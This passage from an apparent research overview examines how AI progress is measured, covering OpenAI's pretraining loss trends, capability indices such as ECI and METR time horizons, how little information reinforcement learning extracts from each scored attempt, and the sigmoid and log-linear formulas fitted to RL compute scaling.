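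Without those figures, the scaling law still narrows the possibilities. Write C for effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If the exponent γ and the loss floor E stay fixed, then

speed of fall in L = γ × (L − E) × growth rate of ln C

Because the reducible loss, L − E, can only have shrunk over time, the loss can fall seven times as fast only if ln C grows at least seven times as fast. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had grown fourfold a year before 2026, roughly what Gundlach and colleagues assume for a developer that never raises its spending, it would have to grow about 19,000-fold a year after the break, which is not believable. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, 18-fold would be enough. So unless the exponent changed or the measurement is wrong, OpenAI's pretraining must have hardly advanced before 2026,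 and that needs explaining as much as the later speedup does.

A forum user, gw (2026), proposes an explanation of that kind in *gw's Shortform*. gw says it is widely known that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the research it had accumulated and then used compute it hadn't been able to use before. Spud and GPT-6.2 are five or six months apart, enough time for a very large training run, which outside estimates put at three to four months. gw doesn't insist that this explanation is true, but considers it the default hypothesis and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

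Anthropic's figures give this account some support. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, which we would expect if OpenAI had a problem of its own. The two companies used different text, so we can't compare their loss levels directly.

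Catching up would still involve both more compute and better methods, in unknown proportions. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, who works at METR, as saying that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research and development. That suggests better methods account for the larger share, but it is an impression, not a measurement of these 13 models.

The shape of the curve may also be an artefact of the measurement, as Toby Ord has suggested. Mowshowitz doubts this, but grants that it is possible and that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text. GPT-4o also divided text into tokens differently from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the chart may not correct for the change. If the new method uses 10% fewer tokens for the same code, an equally good model will have an 11% higher loss per token. An uncorrected change would make the curve look flatter around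 2024 than it should, but it would not produce a steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

Ord has also pointed out that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code without making them better at anything else. The same problem affects any comparison between models trained on different text. For this reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared text collections from 2019 to 2025 using ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than loss on a fixed dataset, even though the results were noisier. OpenAI could address Ord's point by publishing the same 13 losses for several other kinds of text.

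### Equal loss, unequal ability

Loss describes the base model, so it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan regards this as a serious drawback of using loss as a limit. In a passage that Techkoll summarises, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

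To see what those 22 points mean, we need to know how such an index works. The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the method places models and benchmarks on one scale even though no model has taken every test. In its usual form, the method assumes that

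score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the benchmark and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores together. With s = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. One unit more ability gives 73%, two units give 88% and three give 95%.

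This removes the main defect of a single benchmark, where scores bunch up near the top. But two steps on the index count as equal only because of the assumed curve, and the size of a point is a convention. The scores also shift a little when the data or the fitting method changes. For example, Epoch AI lists o3 at 147.1 rather than 149. It lists o1, the reasoning model before o3, at 142.7.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate. We can't credit all of them to reinforcement learning, because Epoch AI lists several changes that developers made within a few months: heavier reinforcement learning, more compute for each answer and models that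 write out their reasoning. All of these require compute, so the comparison shows that improving the base model is not the only worthwhile use of compute, but not that the other methods need little of it.

OpenAI's loss and its capability scores also began improving faster at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist split the ECI trend by company. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, and OpenAI alone was responsible. Anthropic's models had a similar doubling in late 2025, which nostalgebraist suspects was the same change arriving later. OpenAI's capability trend steepened in 2024, when its loss was almost flat. Its loss began to fall steeply in 2026, but its capability trend did not steepen then. Techkoll reports no break at that point in either ECI or the METR Capability Index.

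The missing break is puzzling because METR expects a base model's loss to be related to at least some aspects of intelligence. In December 2026, three METR researchers tentatively suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason for longer, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores without a drop in loss. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. If OpenAI's progress before 2026 came mostly from this skill and its later progress mostly from lower loss, the index could rise steadily throughout. Researchers could test this explanation by giving old and new models the same small limit on output tokens. If they are right, the scores should show a break in 2026, and the 2024 break should shrink or disappear.

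There is some evidence on the second prediction. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in four measures and found none in one of them, an index based on the WeirdML V2 test. A single straight line fitted that index best. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such restricted settings. This explanation differs slightly from METR's, and one test isn't enough to tell which is right.

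Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* directly estimates how much ability can improve at constant loss. It covers 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted an equation that predicts the ECI score from the loss and the release date. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at constant loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

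Ivanov also measured loss on web pages, code and a mixture of other text, and the choice of text made little difference. This weakens Ord's objection to OpenAI's use of code, at least if OpenAI's models resemble the open ones.

The 52% includes the effect of everything except loss that changed over those 18 months. That may include more reinforcement learning, better practice tasks, closer attention to the benchmarks in the index, and training on the output of stronger closed models, which an open developer can do but a leader can't. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the closed frontier, particularly if a limit on loss led a company to put all its effort into the remaining methods. The estimate is rough because it is based on 19 models, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that capability depends only on loss.

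In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that later training alone could turn today's base models into an AI researcher better than any human. Raschka puts more weight on the base model, which supplies the knowledge that later training only makes accessible. Nobody has measured how far developers can go without better base models. If Larsen and colleagues are right, the large amount of compute needed to lower loss may soon matter much less than the compute needed for reinforcement learning.

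Larsen and colleagues also give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. Pachocki's own list of difficulties includes the gains that occur outside pretraining and the unknown floor on loss. Without knowing the floor for OpenAI's code, we can't say whether a fall of 0.12 removed a tenth of the reducible loss or half of it.

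### Slowing, steady or accelerating

Whether progress appears to be slowing can depend on how it is measured. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was once the standard test of general knowledge, Understanding AI gives scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Measured in points, the last two gains were 2.3 and 1.5, which looks like a slowdown. But about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. The gap to 93% shrank from 6.6 points to 4.3 and then to 2.8, a 35% reduction each time, which looks steady.

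Suppose a job has many steps, any mistake ruins it, and the chance of a mistake at each step halves every year.

| Year | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Success on 20-step jobs | Success on 100-step jobs | Longest job with even odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40 | 44% | 2% | 17 steps |
| 2 | 20 | 67% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 3 | 10 | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 4 | 5 | 90% | 61% | 138 steps |

All the columns describe the same model. The number of mistakes avoided each year falls from 20 to 10 to 5. On the short jobs, the yearly gain falls from 23 points to 15 and then 9 (from the unrounded figures), but on the long jobs it rises from 12 points to 23 and then 24. The length of the longest job grows by 17 steps, then 35, then 69. That last column would plot as a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

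METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, resembles the last column. It is the length of software task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Epoch AI reports that both the time horizon and the best ECI score began growing faster in 2024, but by different amounts. Growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October, and growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April.

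How hard it is to multiply a model's time horizon by ten depends on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant rate would appear to improve quickly over the first range and slowly over the second.

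The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for the fact that METR knows the human times only roughly, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which remains untested.

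Combining many tests avoids relying on any one of them, but it can hide changes that matter to users. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, compared with 40% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored about 45 points lower than Sol on GDPval-AA, a rating of economically valuable work. Measurement is also getting harder, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

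The length of job a model can complete grows faster as its mistakes fall, but each doubling can still take much more compute than the last. Suppose that each halving of mistakes in the table took 50 times the compute, which is roughly what it takes to halve the reducible loss. The longest job would double each time, but each doubling would take 50 times as much compute as the one before. A developer would get a constant return on compute only if a job twice as long were worth 50 times as much. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the tasks that AI models could complete kept getting longer. Lower loss can't explain most of that growth, so to find the compute behind it, we have to look mainly at reinforcement learning and at the compute that models use to answer.

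## What a model learns from each reinforcement learning attempt

Because reinforcement learning often provides only one score for a whole attempt, some writers conclude that it teaches a model very little for the compute it uses.

### One update, step by step

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave an unusually full account of a large RL run. The company started from a pretrained model and trained it on problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. Each update of the resulting model, R1-Zero, went as follows:

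1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, 512 in all. The attempts differed because the model chose its tokens partly at random.
2. A checker scored each attempt, for instance by comparing the final answer with the known one.
3. The training program compared each score with the others on the same problem. It subtracted the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation, which gave the attempt's advantage.
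4. The program adjusted the parameters to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. It also limited how far one update could move the model.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts pass and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, even those in a mistaken step of an attempt that passed. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter attempts. The approximation works because irrelevant tokens appear about equally often in passes and failures, so their effects mostly cancel over many attempts.

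R1-Zero made 10,400 updates. Its score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Pretraining uses six FLOP per parameter for each token, about two to run the model and four to work out the adjustments. RL needs another two to write the token, so it takes about a third more arithmetic per token. The difference in time is much larger because a model writes its tokens one after another, whereas the training program can process all the tokens of a finished attempt at once. In the tests reported in *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), writing the attempts took 50% to 76% of the time for each update. *RollVerify* (2026) puts the usual share at 70% to 80%.

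### How much information a score carries

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord argues that an hour of RL gives a model only a thousandth to a millionth as much information as an hour of pretraining.

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. The earlier text makes the next token fairly predictable, so Ord estimates that a model gets only about 3 bits from each token for most of pretraining. The scaling law predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, which is 2.8 bits per token, close to his estimate.

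A pass-or-fail score carries much less. If the pass rate is p, the average information in one score is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

The formula averages the surprise of each result, weighted by how often it happens. At a pass rate of 50%, a score carries 1 bit. At 1%, a pass is very informative but rare, and a failure is expected, so a score carries only about 0.08 bits on average. The table shows how many tokens a model has to write for each bit.

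| Pass rate | Bits per attempt | Tokens per bit, attempts of 10,000 tokens | Tokens per bit, attempts of a million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 21,000 | 2.1 million |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 124,000 | 12 million |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.011 | 877,000 | 88 million |

Ord uses 10,000 tokens per attempt for the first generation of reasoning models and guesses a million for software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Pretraining yields 3 bits of information per token. RL at its best pass rate yields about 30,000 times less per token with the shorter attempts and 3 million times less with the longer ones. The low end of Ord's published range fits attempts of a few hundred tokens.

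These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, as Ord says, and the pretraining limit is especially loose. With the constants published in 2022, about 2.4 of Chinchilla's 2.8 bits per token come from the irreducible loss, which no amount of training can remove. That leaves about 0.36 bits to learn, which would cut both ratios roughly eightfold. The RL figure is also too high, because whether an attempt passes is partly luck. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but if bits are the right measure, a gap of several thousand times or more is very likely.

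### Tasks the model almost never solves

Ord's main comparison assumes a pass rate near 50%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extended it to low pass rates in *bits per sample* (2025). Patel calculates information per FLOP by multiplying attempts per FLOP by information per attempt. Long attempts reduce the number of attempts per FLOP, and low pass rates reduce the information per attempt.

Patel's example is an untrained model that has to complete "The sky is". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it has a one in 100,000 chance of choosing "blue". Pretraining shows the model the right answer, which provides 16.6 bits of information. RL only tells the model whether its guess was right, which provides about 0.0002 bits on average, some 90,000 times less. The attempt in this example is one token long, so this gap doesn't include the added penalty for long attempts.

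Patel then plots the information per attempt against the logarithm of the pass rate, assuming that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes the same compute. On that chart, RL comes close to pretraining only in a narrow strip at the end. The assumption is doubtful, because scaling laws describe how errors shrink. If each tenfold cut in the failure rate took the same compute, raising the pass rate from 90% to 99% would take as much compute as raising it from 99% to 99.9%, and much more of training would happen at high pass rates. But under either assumption, a model learns almost nothing from RL on tasks it rarely solves.

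Low pass rates also make updates erratic. If every attempt at a problem fails, each score equals the group average and every advantage is zero. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group of n attempts contains both a pass and a failure as 1 − pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ, where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 5%, that chance is 34% for 8 attempts and 81% for 32. When a group of 32 contains a single pass, the pass gets an advantage of 5.6 and each failure only −0.18, so one lucky attempt largely decides the update.

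Pu and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters to operate simulated everyday apps by writing code. Using groups of 8 attempts instead of 32 lowered its final success rate by 16.4 percentage points. The model also made a quarter as many attempts in the run with smaller groups, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from group size alone.

In theory, the problem can be far worse. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that with pass-or-fail scores, any method can, in the worst case, need exponentially many scored attempts to improve much on its starting model. Developers try to avoid such cases. Patel points out that more pretraining and longer reasoning raise the pass rate before RL begins, and that developers can order tasks so that difficulty rises with the model's ability. However, if the model never solves a task, RL can't teach it that task until some other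 kind of training makes it solvable.

### Waiting for the score

Longer tasks also delay the score. Ord quotes Steve Newman on training models for work that lasts a month: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." R1-Zero's training made 10,400 updates in about 198 hours on 512 chips, an average of 69 seconds per update. If each update had to wait for a month-long project, the same training would take almost 870 years.

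A project that takes a person a month may take an AI much less time. In the slowest workload that Gholipour and colleagues tested, attempts of up to 8,192 tokens took about 645 seconds. At that speed, a million-token attempt would take about 22 hours, and 10,400 updates would take 26 years. Faster chips would shorten these times, but not the wait for a laboratory experiment or a customer's reply.

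Running attempts in parallel solves part of the problem. A thousand copies of a model working on month-long projects produce a thousand scores in a month, so a developer with more chips can collect more bits in the same time. But all of those scores come from the same version of the model. Averaging them makes the next update more accurate, whereas a thousand successive updates would let the model try something different after each one.

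The delay matters less if a few updates are enough. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), RL often brings strong gains in as few as ten updates. Ten monthly updates would be slow but feasible. Developers may also be able to train on shorter tasks than the ones they care about. Pu and colleagues limited their model to 50 turns in training. When they allowed it 100 turns and more text in testing, its success rate on a test that included unfamiliar apps rose from 54.6% to 66.1%. However, doubling the number of turns is a much smaller step than going from tasks that take hours to tasks that take months.

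Parallel attempts also finish at different times. In one workload that Gholipour and colleagues measured, the median attempt took 5 seconds, but the slowest attempt in one update took 94 seconds, and everything else had to wait for it. Across their workloads, the chips that wrote the attempts sat idle for 17% to 57% of the writing time. A scheduler that knew the length of every attempt in advance finished within 0.2% of the standard scheduler's time, because the longest attempt determined the finishing time.

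Longer attempts can make the delay worse. *BatchGen* (2026) reports tests in which the last eight or fewer attempts, each over 40,000 tokens long, accounted for 30% to 80% of the writing time. Adding chips helps only up to a point. In *ROSE* (2026), it cut the average writing time from 607 to 435 seconds. Some tasks have become very long. The agent in *T1* (2026) makes more than 300 tool calls on some of them, and its training runs for days.

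Developers can avoid some of the waiting by training on whichever attempts have finished. *RollVerify* describes systems that pause long attempts and resume them later, or that learn from attempts by earlier versions of the model. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a single attempt per task, so training on an attempt doesn't have to wait for others at the same task. Gholipour and colleagues stop the slowest attempts once enough others at the same problem have finished. Combining this with moving attempts between chips cut writing time by 24% to 34% without lowering the final scores.

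An attempt by an older version of the model is a poorer guide to what the current version should change. When Pu and colleagues made two updates from each batch of attempts instead of one, the final success rate was 17.4 points lower, though they ran each variant only once. R1-Zero made 16 updates from each round of 8,192 attempts and still improved greatly, so the harm evidently depends on the details of the method.

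### Whether each attempt teaches less as training continues

If RL yielded 100,000 times less information per FLOP than pretraining throughout training, it would need more compute by a constant factor, which would shift the compute curve without changing its slope. Ord's ratio can therefore show that RL needs a lot of compute, but it doesn't support step 3 of the argument, that each gain needs a multiple of the updates before it. Step 3 would require the information per FLOP to fall as training proceeds.

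A model learns less from each attempt as it masters its training tasks. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of problems with only correct attempts keeps rising during training, and the model learns nothing from these problems. *AAPO* (2025) reports the same pattern. In experiments by Pu and colleagues, groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten updates, and groups in which every attempt passed later predominated. The hardest tasks remained informative the longest.

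At a pass rate of 99%, only about 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a failure, so the model has to write nearly seven groups to get a useful one. The method in *DAPO* discards the uninformative groups and continues until it has a full batch, which reached the same performance sooner. Supplying harder tasks is a better remedy. The decline in learning per attempt therefore comes largely from a shortage of suitable tasks, which costs money to fix but isn't inherent to RL. In pretraining, too, the model learns less from each token as the loss approaches its floor.

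Longer attempts are a more serious problem. R1-Zero's average attempt grew roughly in a straight line, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over the first 8,000 updates, although nobody had told the model to write more. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, and 100 times the compute pays for only 10 times as many updates. More generally, if length grows as the k-th power of the number of updates, then

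number of updates ∝ C^(1/(k+1))

where C is total compute. This does change the slope. With k = 1, a gain that would have taken 10 times the compute at a constant length takes 100 times.

Some of the compute used for longer attempts improves the answers, even though it seems to yield fewer bits. R1-Zero learned to check its work and try other approaches, which takes more tokens but helps it solve harder problems. When DeepSeek raised the limit on attempt length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at update 8,200, performance jumped.

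Attempts also get longer as developers train models on harder tasks. Zhang gives typical lengths of about 500 tokens for easy mathematics, 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems, and 100,000 to more than 500,000 for agents that use tools. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to task length, doubling the task length doubles the compute per bit. This will continue as long as developers rely on a single score at the end of each attempt, which is why *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats finer-grained feedback as the central technical problem in training for long tasks.

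A doubling of compute is still small compared with pretraining, where halving the reducible loss takes about 30 to 90 times the compute. The compute needed would rise faster if longer tasks also required more bits, but we can't determine from the information argument whether they do. We can measure the combined effect only by fitting curves of performance against RL compute.

### Small updates with large effects

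Bits measure how surprising a score is, not how useful it is. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) calculates that R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts could supply at most 5.3 million bits. By Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, pretraining gets that much from 1.8 million tokens, or about fifteen novels. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, a gain no one would expect from pretraining on fifteen more novels.

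*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* offers what it calls a speculative explanation. Most of the information in pretraining has little to do with any particular task, such as which of several words a writer happened to choose, whereas an RL score concerns only whether the model succeeded. As evidence, the post compares RL with training a model to predict the tokens of its own successful attempts, which gives it an error to learn from at every token. This would easily beat RL if bits per token were what mattered, but in practice it works less well.

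Experiments with very small updates suggest that a few bits can be enough. Thinking Machines froze a model's original parameters and trained only a small add-on. For RL on mathematics problems, training even the smallest add-on, which had 3 million parameters compared with the model's 8 billion, worked as well as training the whole model. In one experiment, the scores could supply at most 320,000 bits, so the add-on could easily store everything the model could have learned from them.

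In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to change just 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a model with about 7 billion parameters. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead raised it to only 83%. The RL run's roughly 90,000 attempts could provide at most 90,000 bits of information, but the changes fit into 208 bits.

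The GSM8K result probably overstates how much the model learned from those 208 bits. In a separate comparison by Morris and colleagues, the same model scores 88.2% before any training, so part of the gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected way. Their results on six tests, most of them harder, are more convincing. Training 196 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 53.2%, and training all the model's parameters raised it to 55.2%. Llama, another family of models, needed about ten times as many trained parameters for the same results. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

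If so, the few bits are useful only because of pretraining, and the total compute and energy behind an RL gain should include part of what was used to train the base model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* likewise predicts that RL will work only for abilities that require a small change to the base model. RL could not teach a language from scratch, for example, because that would take far too many bits.

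Pu and colleagues provide evidence from outside mathematics. They trained a model with RL on only 90 tasks, and its roughly 259,000 attempts provided at most 259,000 bits of information. Its success rate rose from 32.4% to 83.2% on new tasks, and from 19.7% to 66.1% on the test that included unfamiliar apps. Before RL, the model solved only 58.9% and 37.7% of the tasks, respectively, at least once in four tries. RL therefore helped more than a few retries would have, although the original model might have solved many more tasks with hundreds of tries.

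Ord accepts that some bits are worth more than others, but his best guess is that the shortage of information limits how broadly a model learns. RL can make a model very good at a narrow skill, whereas pretraining improves thousands of skills its developers never had in mind. Patel sees signs of this in models that excel at coding competitions but leave obvious bugs in real software. If Ord is right, a developer who wants general ability has to pay for RL on many skills separately, and the cost depends on how many of those skills carry over to other work. The results with unfamiliar apps show that some skills carry over, but only between very similar tasks.

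## How performance grows with reinforcement learning compute

To decide how much to spend on RL, a developer needs to know how much ten times the compute would improve performance. A single score can't show this, so researchers train a model for a long time, test it at intervals and fit a curve to the results. They mostly use one of two formulas, which give similar predictions over the range that most experiments cover, but only one predicts that more compute eventually stops helping.

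### Two formulas for the same results

The simpler formula is log-linear:

R(C) = R_ref + S × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Here R is the pass rate, C is the RL compute and R_ref is the pass rate at some reference amount of compute, C_ref. Every tenfold increase in compute adds S points. The other formula is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

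R₀ is the pass rate before RL, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 80% and reaches the halfway point, 50%, after 100 units of compute, with B = 1. The last column below shows the log-linear curve with the same value and slope at that point.

| RL compute | Sigmoid | Log-linear |
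|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 40.0% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 200 | 60.0% | 60.4% |
| 400 | 68.0% | 70.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.5% | 84.5% |
| 10,000 | 79.4% | 119.1% |

From 50 to 200 units of compute, the curves differ by less than half a point, well within the noise of most tests. At 1,000 units they differ by ten points, and at 10,000 the log-linear curve gives an impossible pass rate.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, explain mathematically why both formulas fit so well. In their simplified account, a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and RL makes the valid strategies more probable. They calculate that either formula matches the resulting improvement to within 1%, as long as the probability of picking a valid strategy rises by no more than 30 percentage points. A good fit to a short run is therefore not evidence for one formula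 over the other.

Both formulas support step 3 of the argument, that each gain requires multiplying the compute used so far. For equal gains in points, the multiple stays the same on the log-linear curve but grows on the upper half of the sigmoid. The sigmoid also has a ceiling that the model can't pass with any amount of compute.

When compute C is far above C_mid, the gap between the pass rate and the ceiling A shrinks in proportion to 1/C^B, so halving the gap takes 2^(1/B) times the compute. Pretraining loss follows the same kind of power law, with the irreducible loss in place of the ceiling. A better RL method can lower C_mid, which reduces the compute needed for a given score by a constant factor. It can also raise B, which makes the gap shrink faster as compute grows, or raise A, which allows scores that the old method could not reach with any amount of compute.

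### What sets the ceiling and what sets the speed

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public study of these curves. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers kept 1,000 of the problems out of training and had the model attempt each of them 16 times after every 100 updates.

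*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* tests changes to the training method one at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, and combines the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. In a 100,000 GPU-hour run of ScaleRL, a sigmoid fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. In another run, which trained a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours held up to 45,000. Both predictions cover less than a threefold increase in compute, and the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress is less regular.

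The ceiling depended on the training method, sometimes on small details. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. The ceiling also rose with a different rule for turning scores into model adjustments, larger batches, longer attempts and a larger model. The larger model, Scout, surpassed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute.

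Other choices mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. These included how to average the error over tokens and attempts, and how to scale the advantages. Keeping the chips that generate attempts running while others update the model also saved a good deal of compute, because fewer chips sat idle.

The division between ceiling and speed is less clear than this suggests. When Khatri and colleagues removed one element at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling hardly moved, even when that element was the extra precision. Ceilings varied by about two points either way across three identical runs, so small differences mean little. When one improvement is removed, others apparently compensate for it. The extra precision still helped Scout, and the researchers keep such elements as a safeguard.

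Some of the changes that raised the performance ceiling also slowed early progress. Allowing attempts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 made the model worse at first but better later, as did using larger batches. In both cases, a developer who chose a method after a short trial would have picked the one that did worse in the long run.

RL needed little extra compute to approach its ceiling. ScaleRL had an exponent B of about 2.0, compared with 1.8 when it used an older rule for the adjustments. Halving the gap to the ceiling therefore took about 1.4 or 1.5 times the compute, whereas halving the reducible loss in pretraining takes 30 to 90 times. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain took about nine times the compute. But these multiples apply to one model on one kind of problem, and they don't measure the compute needed to raise the ceiling.

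These results cast some doubt on step 4, the claim that no change of method removes the pattern. Khatri and colleagues changed the exponent a little and the ceiling a lot, using mostly existing methods. They have not shown that such improvements can continue indefinitely, and every recipe they tested still had a ceiling.

### Whether real training runs flatten

A ceiling of this kind is specific to one model and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues added compute by training repeatedly on the same problems, so the model would eventually have had little left to learn from them even if RL itself had no limit.

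In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit when they varied the number of attempts at each problem. Their experiments covered three models and took about 120,000 GPU-hours. With few attempts per problem, the pass rate rose quickly and levelled off early. More attempts kept it rising for longer, so the best number of attempts grew with the compute budget. It stopped growing at 512 on the easier problems, although the researchers tried up to 2,048, and it stopped sooner on the harder ones. They consider this limit natural when the model and the problems stay fixed, and compare it to enlarging a model in pretraining without adding text.

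If training is short of fresh material, the developer can add variety. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated three things that a developer can add when training agents: environments, such as websites or software projects; tasks within them; and attempts at each task. Adding environments had the largest scaling exponent and adding attempts the smallest, for every model, subject and training method measured. Dividing the budget accordingly made training up to 1.7 times as compute-efficient as the common practice of only adding attempts.

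Cheng, Huang and colleagues directly tested which formula predicts better. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 updates of each run, where the formulas were often nearly indistinguishable, and then continued training until update 350, by which point each run had used nearly twice as much compute as in those first 200 updates.

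The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear curve. The mixed run flattened, and the sigmoid predicted its average score better, while the log-linear curve overestimated it by a growing amount. Predictions were reliable for mathematics tests but less so for coding and planning. With one run of each kind and only a doubling of compute, the experiment can't establish why one flattened and the other didn't. It does show that a log-linear curve can become inaccurate soon after the data end, and that performance need not level off soon.

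Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the commercial model's pass rate on its training tasks grew log-linearly with the number of RL updates, and that its accuracy on tasks outside the training set also rose smoothly. The announcement promotes a new product, and it measures training in updates instead of compute. If attempts get longer during training, as they did for R1-Zero, each update uses more compute, so the trend against updates overstates the return on compute.

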